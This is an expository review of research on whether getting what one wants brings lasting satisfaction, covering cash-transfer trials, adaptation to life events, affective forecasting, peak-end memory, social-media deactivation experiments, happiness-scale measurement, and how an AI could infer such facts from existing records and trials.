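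In poorer countries, money seems to help for years, though the size of the benefit varies. Romero and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of cash, assets and other economic help, and found that wellbeing improved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (SD) about two years later. The improvement was 0.15 SD for unconditional cash, and effects decayed over time. *Does money buy happiness?* (2018) reports that women who received money from a government programme in 90 rural communities in Zambia were happier by 0.19 to 0.25 SD after three and four years. But *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* reports that a programme in Ecuador had no effect or a negative one on the mental health of mothers in the poorest families, even though it helped their young children develop.

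### Marriage, unemployment and disability

Researchers can't assign people to marry or lose their jobs, so they follow large groups for years. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used a yearly survey of German households. On average, life satisfaction rose around the time of the wedding and returned to its earlier level within a few years. But people differed widely, and those who reacted most strongly at first tended to stay far from their earlier level.

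Replication Index (2026), in a chapter on wellbeing, objects that adaptation theory can't explain couples who are still happy together after fifty years. That is a fair point against the view that everyone adapts to everything, but it doesn't show that marriage made these couples happy, because they might have been just as happy single. The German averages are ambiguous too, because couples usually get much of what they want from each other before the wedding, and a comparison that starts shortly before it will understate the gain.

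The effects of bad events last longer. In later work with the same survey, Lucas and colleagues found that people who lost their jobs were less satisfied for years, and on average did not fully recover even after finding new work. People who became seriously disabled also had a lasting drop in satisfaction. In the 1978 lottery study, the 29 people paralysed in accidents rated themselves as less happy than the comparison group, though the study is sometimes cited as evidence that such effects don't last.

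The contrast between marriage and unemployment fits the version of the toy model in which expectations rise faster than they fall. It isn't strong evidence for that version, because unemployment brings new frustrations every week, and a person may adapt to each one and still be unhappy. But the contrast is evidence against the conclusion, which people sometimes draw from adaptation, that it hardly matters whether they get what they want.

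*Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* (2012), a meta-analysis by Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, found no single pattern of adaptation across events. Events also tended to affect people's judgements of their lives more than their moods, much as the lottery prizes did in Sweden.

### Small desires and long-term goals

Most desires are for things like a snack, a nap or a look at one's phone. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave adults in Germany smartphones that signalled them several times a day for a week. At each signal, people reported whether they had just felt a desire and, if so, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, and whether they had acted on it.

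In *The Spoiled Pleasure of Giving in to Temptation* (2013), Hofmann, Kotabe and Luhmann then looked at how people felt after satisfying a desire. People got less of a lift when the desire conflicted with a goal, and guilt seemed to account for part of the difference. These results suggest that the suffering comes from wanting two incompatible things. If it came from satisfying a desire, a nap on a free Sunday should hurt as much as one taken instead of revising for an exam. The study can't settle the matter, because people chose when to give in, and they reported their feelings too soon afterwards to capture later regret.

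Sheldon and Elliot found a similar pattern over a longer period in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being* (1999). Students listed their personal goals and rated their reasons for pursuing them. They pursued some goals because they enjoyed or believed in them, and others out of guilt or pressure. Over the following months, attaining goals did more for the wellbeing of students who had pursued them out of enjoyment or belief. A student who passes a law exam to please her father achieves her goal, but she may enjoy it less than a classmate who loves the law.

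This evidence is also correlational, since students who like their goals may differ from the others in many ways. Still, it suggests that a machine trying to predict the effect of satisfying a desire should find out why the person has it, as well as what she wants.

### Does craving less mean suffering less?

To test the Buddhist prediction properly, researchers would have to reduce people's craving and check whether they then suffered less. Meditation training is the nearest thing to a treatment that reduces craving, and there have been many randomised trials of it.

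The results of meditation trials depend heavily on the comparison group. If the other participants are on a waiting list, the meditators may do better because they have a kind teacher, a weekly meeting and the expectation of improvement. Goyal and colleagues, in *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (2014), therefore reviewed only trials in which the comparison group also did something. They found that mindfulness programmes, which train people to attend to their present experience without judging it, brought small to moderate improvements in anxiety, depression and pain, but found no evidence that meditation worked better than specific treatments such as drugs or exercise. A large later trial in British schools found mindfulness lessons no better for teenagers' mental health than the usual teaching of social and emotional skills.

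Meditation can also do harm. Some meditators report anxiety, low mood or a disturbing sense of unreality. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because researchers in many trials did not check for harm systematically. On a simple version of the prediction, any practice aimed at loosening desire reduces suffering, so we would not expect these cases.

The larger problem is that these trials mostly measured distress, not craving. A meditator may become less anxious because she craves less, but it may equally be because she is rested or has made friends in the class. Studies of smokers come closer, because researchers ask participants about craving directly. In some of them, people trained in mindfulness still felt the urge to smoke but acted on it less often. These results don't show whether the urge had stopped hurting.

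A useful study would measure how strongly and urgently people want particular things, measure their distress separately and at other times, and compare meditation with an equally pleasant class that did not affect craving. A questionnaire built on Gloor's definition of craving would not help, because high scorers would report more distress almost automatically. If distress fell only where craving had fallen first, the Buddhist prediction would have real support.

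### How the predictions fare

People often become less satisfied over time, but what they become less satisfied with varies. The German recipients grew less pleased with their income but remained pleased with their lives, and the Swedish winners showed a similar split between their finances and everything else. An AI that knew only that people generally adapt would have predicted half of these results incorrectly.

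The prediction that gains vanish entirely does not hold in general. It fits the American trial, where the recipients' material advantage may have vanished as well, and it roughly fits the average marriage. The Swedish and German results contradict it. The Swedish results are especially hard to dismiss because the study was large and chance played a role in assigning the prizes.

The money studies give almost no support to the old claim that getting what one wants leads to suffering. On average, people who received money ended up either better off or about where they would have been without it. The mothers in Ecuador may be an exception, and averages can hide individuals whom a windfall ruins. But saying that satisfied desires lead to suffering does not explain what went wrong for those people.

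We still don't know whether people who crave less suffer less. The meditation trials are consistent with that idea, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

No one could have predicted by argument alone how the results of the two three-year trials would differ. A theorist could have argued beforehand that people would adjust to the money and lose its benefit, or that the benefit would last because they would use the money to build better lives. Both arguments are sensible, and each fits one of the trials. The familiar principle that money matters more to people who have less of it would have suggested larger gains for the Americans, who were poorer, but the Germans gained more. Experts also misjudged parts of the American trial. In a survey by Miller and colleagues, their average predictions for participants' self-reported health and exercise were too optimistic.

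## How are people wrong about what will satisfy them?

Most plans depend on an affective forecast, which is a person's prediction of how a future event will make them feel. Fred wants the diamond partly because he expects to enjoy it. Psychologists test such forecasts by asking people how happy they will be if something happens, then asking people it did happen to how happy they are.

People mostly misjudge how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that they predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. This is some evidence against the claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering. If getting what they wanted usually felt bad, even soon afterwards, people would usually be wrong about whether it would feel good.

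### Forecasts of good and bad news

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compares how happy people expected to be after important events with how happy people were afterward. In its best-known study, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post). Former assistant professors from the same college, whose tenure had been decided in the previous ten years, reported how happy they were. Two other studies looked at students' romances and at the 1994 election for governor of Texas. All three used a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

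| Event | Average forecast | Average report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In a relationship for six months or less | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Relationship ended in the last two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Favoured candidate won, a month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Favoured candidate lost, a month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

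People were much too gloomy about the bad outcomes and only a little too hopeful about some of the good ones. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, the exaggeration had an effect size, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.4 for bad outcomes and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, and their answers varied widely. The students who predicted how a breakup would feel were not the ones who had been through one, and those who dread breakups most may take the most care to avoid them. The election study is stronger on this point because the same voters answered before and after, but the researchers reached only 25 of them the second time.

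Gilbert and colleagues attribute the gap to the "psychological immune system", the ways people talk themselves out of feeling bad. Voters whose candidate lost rated the winner, George W. Bush, 2.9 out of 7 before the election and 3.6 a month later, although he had not yet taken office. They had expected their opinion of him to stay the same. In a laboratory study, students were told that they had an unimpressive personality type, according to either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's verdict is easier to dismiss, so it should hurt for less time, but students predicting their reactions did not allow for this.

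The Texans' larger mistake was to expect too much misery from not getting what they wanted, whereas the old warning about desire is that people expect too much from getting it. But losses such as unemployment and serious disability often do lasting harm.

### How much of the error comes from the question

Suppose a psychologist asks you to imagine that your candidate has lost an election, and then asks how happy you will be "in general" a few days later. You might reasonably think she is asking how you will feel about the election. A few days after the loss, she calls and asks how happy you are in general, without mentioning the election, so you answer based on your whole week. Your forecast now looks exaggerated, although you may have accurately predicted how you would feel about the election.

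Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that this misunderstanding had inflated many of the published results. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked 394 students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. The students' predictions were almost the same whether the question was about their happiness in general or their happiness about his victory. After he won, the researchers asked half the students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result. Supporters of both candidates had overestimated the effect on their general happiness, the losing side by a wide margin. But the losing side had accurately predicted how they would feel about the result, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 with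 the general question and 0.89 with the specific one.

In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75 or 81 per cent said they took it to be about the election.

Their most useful experiment concerned exam grades. Some students answered the usual general question about how happy they would be in the week after a disappointing grade. Others first answered two short questions, about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made it obvious that the general question was about their overall happiness rather than their feelings about the grade. Among students who did get a worse grade than they expected, the first group had predicted a happiness of 4.4 out of 9 and reported 6.4. The second group had predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so the two extra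 questions reduced the error by about two thirds.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 forecasting studies with nearly 10,000 participants. When researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. When researchers asked about the event itself, or asked straight after it, the average error was much smaller, from about zero to 0.37.

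Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion and misclassified some of those it included. They also objected that it mixed ordinary results with results from conditions designed to reduce the bias. Their recalculation raised the error for specific questions asked after a delay from 0.37 to 0.53, and for those asked immediately from about zero to 0.50.

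A rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013), pointed out that the error was still larger for general questions asked after a delay. In its new experiment, some people read a newspaper article about a child's death, while others saw only a summary and predicted how bad they would feel if they read it. The predictions averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Readers who answered immediately averaged 4.3, which was not reliably different, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged only 2.9.

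The feeling faded by a third in only two minutes, and both sides could cite this result as support. It suggests that people know how sad the story will make them while they are thinking about it, but don't realise how soon they will be thinking about something else.

The recalculated averages can't settle the dispute, because each rests on very few studies and on debatable decisions about how to classify them. The exam experiment is better evidence because it kept the event the same and randomly assigned students to the two versions. It shows that the usual method exaggerates the bias but does not create all of it. Levine and colleagues agree with their critics that people overestimate the effect of events on their general mood. For example, a woman who has lost her job may correctly predict that she will feel wretched whenever she remembers it, but overestimate how often she will remember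 it.

### Wanting without liking

Forecasting errors are false beliefs that more knowledge might correct. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which an animal pursues something it doesn't enjoy, or fails to pursue something it does.

Berridge and colleagues judge whether a rat enjoys a taste by its facial expression. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In experiments that began in the late 1980s, the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and many scientists then believed that it produced pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved, even with food beside them, if nobody had fed them. But when the experimenters trickled sugar water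 into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no more sign of liking it.

Berridge concluded that dopamine mainly drives "wanting". He uses quotation marks to distinguish this pull from a considered wish, such as wanting to learn Spanish. "Liking" depends largely on other chemicals and on much smaller areas of the brain.

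With his colleague Terry Robinson, he turned this into a theory of addiction. In susceptible people, repeated use of a drug can make the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The sight of a lighter or a familiar street corner then triggers a powerful urge to take the drug, even if it gives less pleasure than it once did. The urge can return years after withdrawal has ended. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take medicines that imitate dopamine, which supports the theory.

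The theory relies partly on rats' tongue movements, which are only indirect evidence of pleasure. People also keep taking drugs for other reasons, such as avoiding withdrawal, habit, or the bleakness of the rest of their life, and researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes. For most people and most things, wanting and liking roughly match.

Still, Berridge's experiments show that wanting can exist without pleasure, so pursuit doesn't prove enjoyment. An observer who relied only on choices would conclude that an addict enjoys his drug more every year, and an AI system trained on people's choices could make the same mistake. This kind of wanting is probably the closest thing in neuroscience to the craving that Buddhist texts describe, though the experiments don't show that the wanting itself hurts.

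### The longer trial in cold water

People also learn what satisfies them from experience, if they remember it correctly. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this with 32 male students in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, each student kept a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one, plus 30 seconds of milder pain.

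The students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from moment to moment, from 0 to 14. At the 60-second mark the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the two trials had been about equally bad up to then. During the extra 30 seconds, discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points, to about 5.7. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7 over that time, which adds about 210 units of discomfort (7 points × 30 seconds).

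Kahneman and colleagues then asked each student which trial he wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the long one.

Their explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it went on. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the worst moment of each trial, the short trial scores 8.44, because it ended at that moment. The long trial scores about 7.0, the average of 8.34 and 5.69, so by this rule it was milder.

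The rule also accounts for the students who chose differently. Eleven reported little or no relief as the water warmed, so the two trials ended about equally badly for them. Six of them chose the short trial and five the long one. Of the 21 who felt a clear improvement, 17 chose the long trial. The dial might have drawn attention to particular moments, but in a replication without it, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

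Of the 32 students, 17 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Yet on average the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The wording of the question may explain some of this. Levine and colleagues mention work by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein suggesting that people who rate a past experience assume the question is about its average quality, whatever its length. But the students also had to choose which trial to repeat, and they expected to go through the one they picked.

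Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that anyone who had just finished the first 60 seconds would choose another half-minute in the water over a dry towel. They conclude that the students chose the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier study of patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful at the time. The procedure took between 4 and 69 minutes, but its length made no significant difference to how bad the patients later said it had been.

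### Choosing against happiness

Someone can also knowingly choose the option they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of imaginary options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was two similar jobs, one paying $80,000 a year and allowing about seven and a half hours of sleep on a work night, the other paying $140,000 but with unusual hours that cut into sleep.

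Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but that the exceptions were systematic. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family helped explain choices that predicted happiness did not. A father who takes a tiring job to pay for his daughter's education may know exactly how tired he will be. The choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of what people say they value than of what they do. Still, the findings undermine the inference that people choose wrongly whenever they choose something they expect to make them less happy.

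Real decisions are harder to study because people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay. The economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem in *Heads or Tails* (2021) by inviting people who could not make up their minds to toss a coin on a website, which they did more than 20,000 times. Nobody had to follow the result, but people whose toss came up for a change were considerably more likely to make one. Because the coin was fair, any later difference between them and the people whose toss came up against a change must come from the result itself or from who answered the follow-up survey.

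For important decisions, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, the people whose coin landed on change were happier six months later. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes. This fits the Texas results, since someone who overestimates how long a failure would hurt will take too few risks. However, Levitt's volunteers were already torn between two options, so the result is weak evidence about people who are content where they are. Many volunteers also didn't answer the later survey, and those who had followed the coin and were pleased with the outcome may have been more likely to reply.

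Social media is an everyday example of the same problem. Billions of people choose to use it, and many of them say it is bad for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The typical user had wanted about $100 to do this. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and wanted less money to give it up again.

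In 2025, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published results from two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 election with about 35,000 users in all. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD. Also in 2025, Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media and found no significant effect on good feelings, bad feelings or satisfaction with life. The large experiments are better evidence, since small studies easily miss an effect of this size. They support the view that the average user would feel better without these services, but only slightly. Participants knew they had left Facebook, so part of even this small gain might come from expecting to feel better.

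If someone feels better without an app but keeps using it, she may have misjudged its effects, she may have a habit she no longer enjoys, or she may value hearing from her cousins more than a small improvement in mood. Only the first involves a false belief. People put a lower price on Facebook after four weeks away from it, which suggests that some of them had learned something about it.

### The experiencing self and the remembering self

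In each of these studies, someone has decided which of two reports is right and used it to correct the other. Gilbert and colleagues correct people's forecasts with their later ratings. In the cold-water study, people's memories are corrected with the dial readings taken at the time. The social-media experiments compare a mood survey with what people were doing voluntarily.

Kahneman later described the conflict as one between two selves. The experiencing self feels each moment, and he calls the sum of those moments experienced utility. The remembering self remembers the experience as a story and makes the decisions. In the cold-water experiment, the short trial causes the experiencing self less pain, but the long one leaves the remembering self with a better memory.

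The main argument for judging pain by the experiencing self rather than by memory is that pain hurts when it happens. If memory determined how bad pain was, a torturer could make an afternoon of torture less bad by adding an hour of milder torture at the end. Few people would accept this if they were the victim.

But people also experience their memories, perhaps for years, so a full account of the cold-water trials would have to include how the students felt whenever they later thought about the trials. The extra half-minute added about 210 units of discomfort. If a gentler ending made the memory better by a tenth of a point, 35 minutes of remembering would make up for it (210 divided by 0.1 is 2,100 seconds). People are unlikely to spend that long thinking about a tub of water, but a woman may well spend it thinking about a difficult birth.

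Memories also affect what people do next. In a trial published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end of some patients' colonoscopies, which caused only mild discomfort. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than other patients did, and there was some evidence that they were more likely to return for another in later years. The extra minutes could therefore benefit a patient, because a later colonoscopy may find a tumour in time to treat it.

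Part of the conflict between the two selves is factual. It depends on how often people recall an episode and what the memory leads them to do, which a machine with good enough data could work out. The rest is a disagreement about value. Two people can agree on how every moment of a life felt, including the moments of remembering, and still disagree about whether the sum of those moments or the person's own judgment of their life matters more. The Swedish lottery winners are a mild example, since they were more satisfied with their lives but did not clearly feel better from day to day.

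### Can a happiness scale rank two groups?

Even if researchers decide which self to believe, happiness remains hard to measure. Most happiness data consist of answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which have a clear order but unclear distances between them. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that researchers cannot use such data to tell which of two groups is happier on average without making further assumptions.

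An invented example shows the basic difficulty. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each answer, and two ways of turning the answers into an average.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Group B | 25 | 45 | 30 | 2.05 | 2.35 |

Group A is happier if the steps between answers are equal, but group B is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is correct.

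This reversal is possible because B has more people than A in both the top and bottom answers. If B had more people in the top answer and fewer in the bottom one, no rescoring of the three answers could put A ahead. But Bond and Lang point out that even this would not show that B is happier, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. A's few "very happy" members might be ecstatic, while B's are barely happy enough to choose that answer.

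Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that unless the two curves have exactly the same spread, which they almost never do, stretching one end of the happiness scale far enough will reverse the ranking of the two groups. They reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research using stretches they consider plausible.

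Most of those who replied accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Chen, Oparina and colleagues propose comparing medians instead of averages. Stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle of each group, or which of those two people is happier. This works only if both groups mean the same thing by their answers, an assumption that Bond and Lang also tested and rejected.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue that many reversals are possible only if people use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's ratings of their jobs, homes and marriages predict whether they will leave them, and that each step down the scale raises the chance of leaving by a roughly similar amount. The ratings would not predict leaving in this way if the numbers had no stable meaning.

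In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use response times to learn how happiness differs among people who choose the same survey answer. They reason that people respond more slowly the closer they are to the border between two answers. In their survey, the usual assumptions failed in some cases, but on the whole the usual conclusions held up.

Bond and Lang are right that the ratings alone can't rank the groups. Other observations, such as how fast people answer and what they do next, seem to provide some of the missing information. The smaller the gap between two averages, relative to the difference in spread, the less you have to stretch the rating scale to reverse it. The 0.041 SD improvement from leaving Instagram is therefore easier to reverse than a difference of half a standard deviation would be.

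### Errors on any yardstick

A strict test would count a choice as an error only if it feels worse at the time, looks worse in memory, and the person would reject it after learning both facts. By this test, choosing the long cold-water trial is not an error, because that trial looks better in memory. Nor is a father's choice of a tiring job when he knows how it will affect him. But some of the beliefs behind such choices are false. A student who thinks the long trial contained less total pain is wrong, whether he cares about how the trial felt or how he remembers it.

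People also overestimate how bad they will feel after bad outcomes, though by less than first reported. Forecasts and later ratings use the same scale, so if a voter predicts a 4 and later reports a 5, the 4 stays lower however the scale is stretched. She might mean something different by "5" after the election, but a month is a short time for that to change. Much of the original effect may come from misunderstood questions, but the rest is a real mistake about how much of one's life an event will occupy. Correcting that mistake would not settle what anyone should choose. An assistant professor who learns that she would recover from losing her post might still want to keep it just as much, because she cares about the research.

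Social media is a weaker example of people being wrong about what will satisfy them. On average, people who left Facebook felt a little better, and afterwards they chose to use it less and valued it less, so their later choices matched how they had felt. But they also knew less about the news, and because the average gain was so small, many of them must have been better off staying.

Addiction is the clearest case. Someone who gets little pleasure from a drug, regrets the past year of using it and wishes he didn't want it has chosen badly by all these standards. Yet he may not be wrong about anything, because he can describe exactly how the evening will go and still go out to buy the drug.

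## Could an AI learn the facts from existing records, without new experiments?

Diaries, surveys, medical files, message histories and the results of old experiments contain an enormous amount of evidence about what satisfies people and what makes them suffer. An AI could read all of it, rather than the small fraction a person could read, and might notice things that people have missed about themselves.

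Learning the facts from existing records would still be empirical investigation. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a departing member of LessWrong complained that people there changed their beliefs because of thought experiments. In the comments, the same writer argued that a thought experiment can only show that something needs testing, but that the test may be looking up data somebody has already collected. How much an AI could learn this way depends on the data as well as on its intelligence.

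### How much could a great mind get from a little data?

Yudkowsky argued for optimism in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one night some of the stars begin to flicker, one every second. The flickers encode a grid of about four million yes-or-no signals. Scientists study the grid for ten years before a second one arrives, and for another ten before the third. The grids are something like frames of a film of another universe, and by the third frame people have worked out most of its physics.

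He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, a new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, twenty such bits would single out one theory from about a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. He also concedes, more importantly for questions about human feelings, that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the observer thinks possible.

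*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, considers a film of two falling apples. Both accelerate downwards at the same rate, and not towards each other. Newton's theory that all masses attract one another can explain this, but only if something about ten trillion trillion times heavier than an apple is out of view. The film fits just as well if the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. The apples do attract each other, but a light breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder, so more footage would not reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s by building equipment with a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a casing to keep out draughts. At the end, titotal admits that the article's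 pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky mostly claims that a great mind would invent the right theory early, while titotal denies that it could tell the theory was right. With human welfare, inventing theories is hardly the main obstacle. Some 2,500 years ago people proposed that desire leads to suffering, but they have since lacked a good way to check it.

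Bayes' rule shows why extra intelligence may not help with the checking. For two theories, A and B, it gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both theories make the data equally likely, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, and the AI's odds don't change. More data of the same kind leaves the fraction at 1. Statisticians call the true answer identifiable if enough data of a given kind could single it out.

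When two theories fit the existing records equally well, an AI could favour the simpler one. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner does this by considering every theory that a computer could run and giving more weight to the shorter ones. This is a good policy in physics, where the laws seem to be short. But human feelings result from a long evolutionary history and many accidents, so there is much less reason to expect the shortest account of them to be correct.

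An AI studying people, though, would have far more evidence than three frames. Two theories that predict the same survey results will often predict different diary entries or brain scans. So the falling apple shows only that records have to vary in ways that distinguish between theories, not that they are useless.

### A promotion that seems to help

An invented example shows a particular weakness of records of human lives. A company has files on 200 employees who all wanted a promotion. Half are calm people and half are anxious. A year after the promotions, everyone rates their wellbeing from 0 to 10.

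| | Number who got it | Their average wellbeing | Number who didn't | Their average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 7 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Anxious | 20 | 4 | 80 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.4 | 100 | 5.1 |

The bottom row is the average for all the people above it. For those who got the promotion it is (80 × 7 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 6.4, and for the rest it is (20 × 7.5 + 80 × 4.5) / 100 = 5.1. An AI that compared these two figures would conclude that the promotion adds 1.3 points of wellbeing. Yet among both calm and anxious people, those who got the promotion are half a point worse off than those who didn't.

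Calm people are happier whatever happens, and in this company they also get most of the promotions. Temperament is therefore a confounder, meaning something that affects both who gets a thing and how they feel afterwards. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a confounder reverses the direction of a result, as temperament does here. A bigger file would not help, because with 200 million employees the AI would still get 1.3, just more precisely.

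If the company recorded temperament, the AI can correct for it by giving both groups the same weight. The average is then 5.5 with the promotion and 6.0 without it, a loss of half a point. This is the standard method of adjusting for measured confounders.

The comparison works only if the people compared don't differ in any other important way. Suppose that the employees who got promoted were also more restless than their colleagues, and that without the promotion they would have averaged 6.5 instead of 7.5 in the calm group, and 3.5 instead of 4.5 in the anxious group. The promotion then raised everyone's wellbeing by half a point. The table is the same in this version, so the AI cannot tell which version is true, however closely it studies the table.

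The AI could choose between the explanations if the files went back further. If restlessness explains the lower ratings, restless people should already have rated their wellbeing about a point lower in the year before the promotions, and older ratings would show whether they did. Even then, something else may have changed in the same year as the promotions, such as a new baby that made some people both more tired and keener to earn more.

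Correcting for everything on file can also mislead an AI. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) notes that education has only a modest link with life satisfaction once researchers account for income, marriage and occupation. But education often leads to a better job and a higher income, so holding these fixed may remove the benefit a researcher wants to measure and make education seem less useful than it is. Correcting for parents' income makes more sense, because it comes before the schooling and helps to pay for it. An AI needs to know which things cause which before it can tell what to correct for, and it can't always learn this from the same data.

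### Chance events and old trials

Confounding disappears when luck decides who gets what, as it did for the Swedish lottery players. Economists call this a natural experiment. An AI with enough records could probably find thousands more that nobody has noticed, in waiting lists, exam cut-offs and alphabetical queues.

Suppose another company draws lots for places on a shortlist. Sixty per cent of the people on the shortlist get promoted, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A year later, average wellbeing is 5.8 in the shortlisted group and 6.0 in the other group. Being shortlisted lowered average wellbeing by 0.2, but it changed whether people were promoted in only 40 per cent of cases. For those people, promotion lowered wellbeing by an average of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

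This calculation needs no information about temperament, because a fair draw puts calm and anxious people in both groups equally. It assumes that the draw affects wellbeing only through the promotion. If people who are shortlisted but not promoted become bitter about it, the calculation wrongly counts their bitterness as an effect of the promotion. It also assumes that being shortlisted never prevents anyone from being promoted. The result covers only people who would be promoted if shortlisted but not otherwise. Someone talented enough to be promoted either way might react quite differently.

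The most useful records are those of randomised trials. An AI could reanalyse thousands of them together, including unpublished ones. But a result from one setting may not hold in another, as the American and German cash payments showed. Vivalt (2026) measures this problem in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, using a collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes. Where at least three papers had measured the same outcome of the same kind of programme, such as the effect of cash on school enrolment, she predicted each paper's result from the others. Half of the predictions missed by more than 0.093 SD, and the average miss was 0.170 SD. Many of the relevant effects on wellbeing, such as the gain from leaving Facebook, are smaller than the average miss.

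### What language models can predict

Large language models are the closest so far to an AI that has learned from the existing records. Their training text includes much of published psychology and economics, along with many people's descriptions of their own lives. How well they predict what people will do or feel is a rough guide to how much an AI can learn from that material.

However, a model can arrive at a correct prediction in several ways. It may recall the result from its training text. It may interpolate, estimating a new case from similar ones on either side, as one might guess a village's temperature from those of the towns around it. Or it may correctly predict what happens in conditions unlike any in its training. The ability to recall or interpolate would do little to help an AI predict how people would feel in a kind of life that nobody has yet lived.

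*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the first big test. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments, with 105,165 American participants, in which different people read different messages and then answered questions. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each message. The researchers used the difference between its average answers to two messages as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

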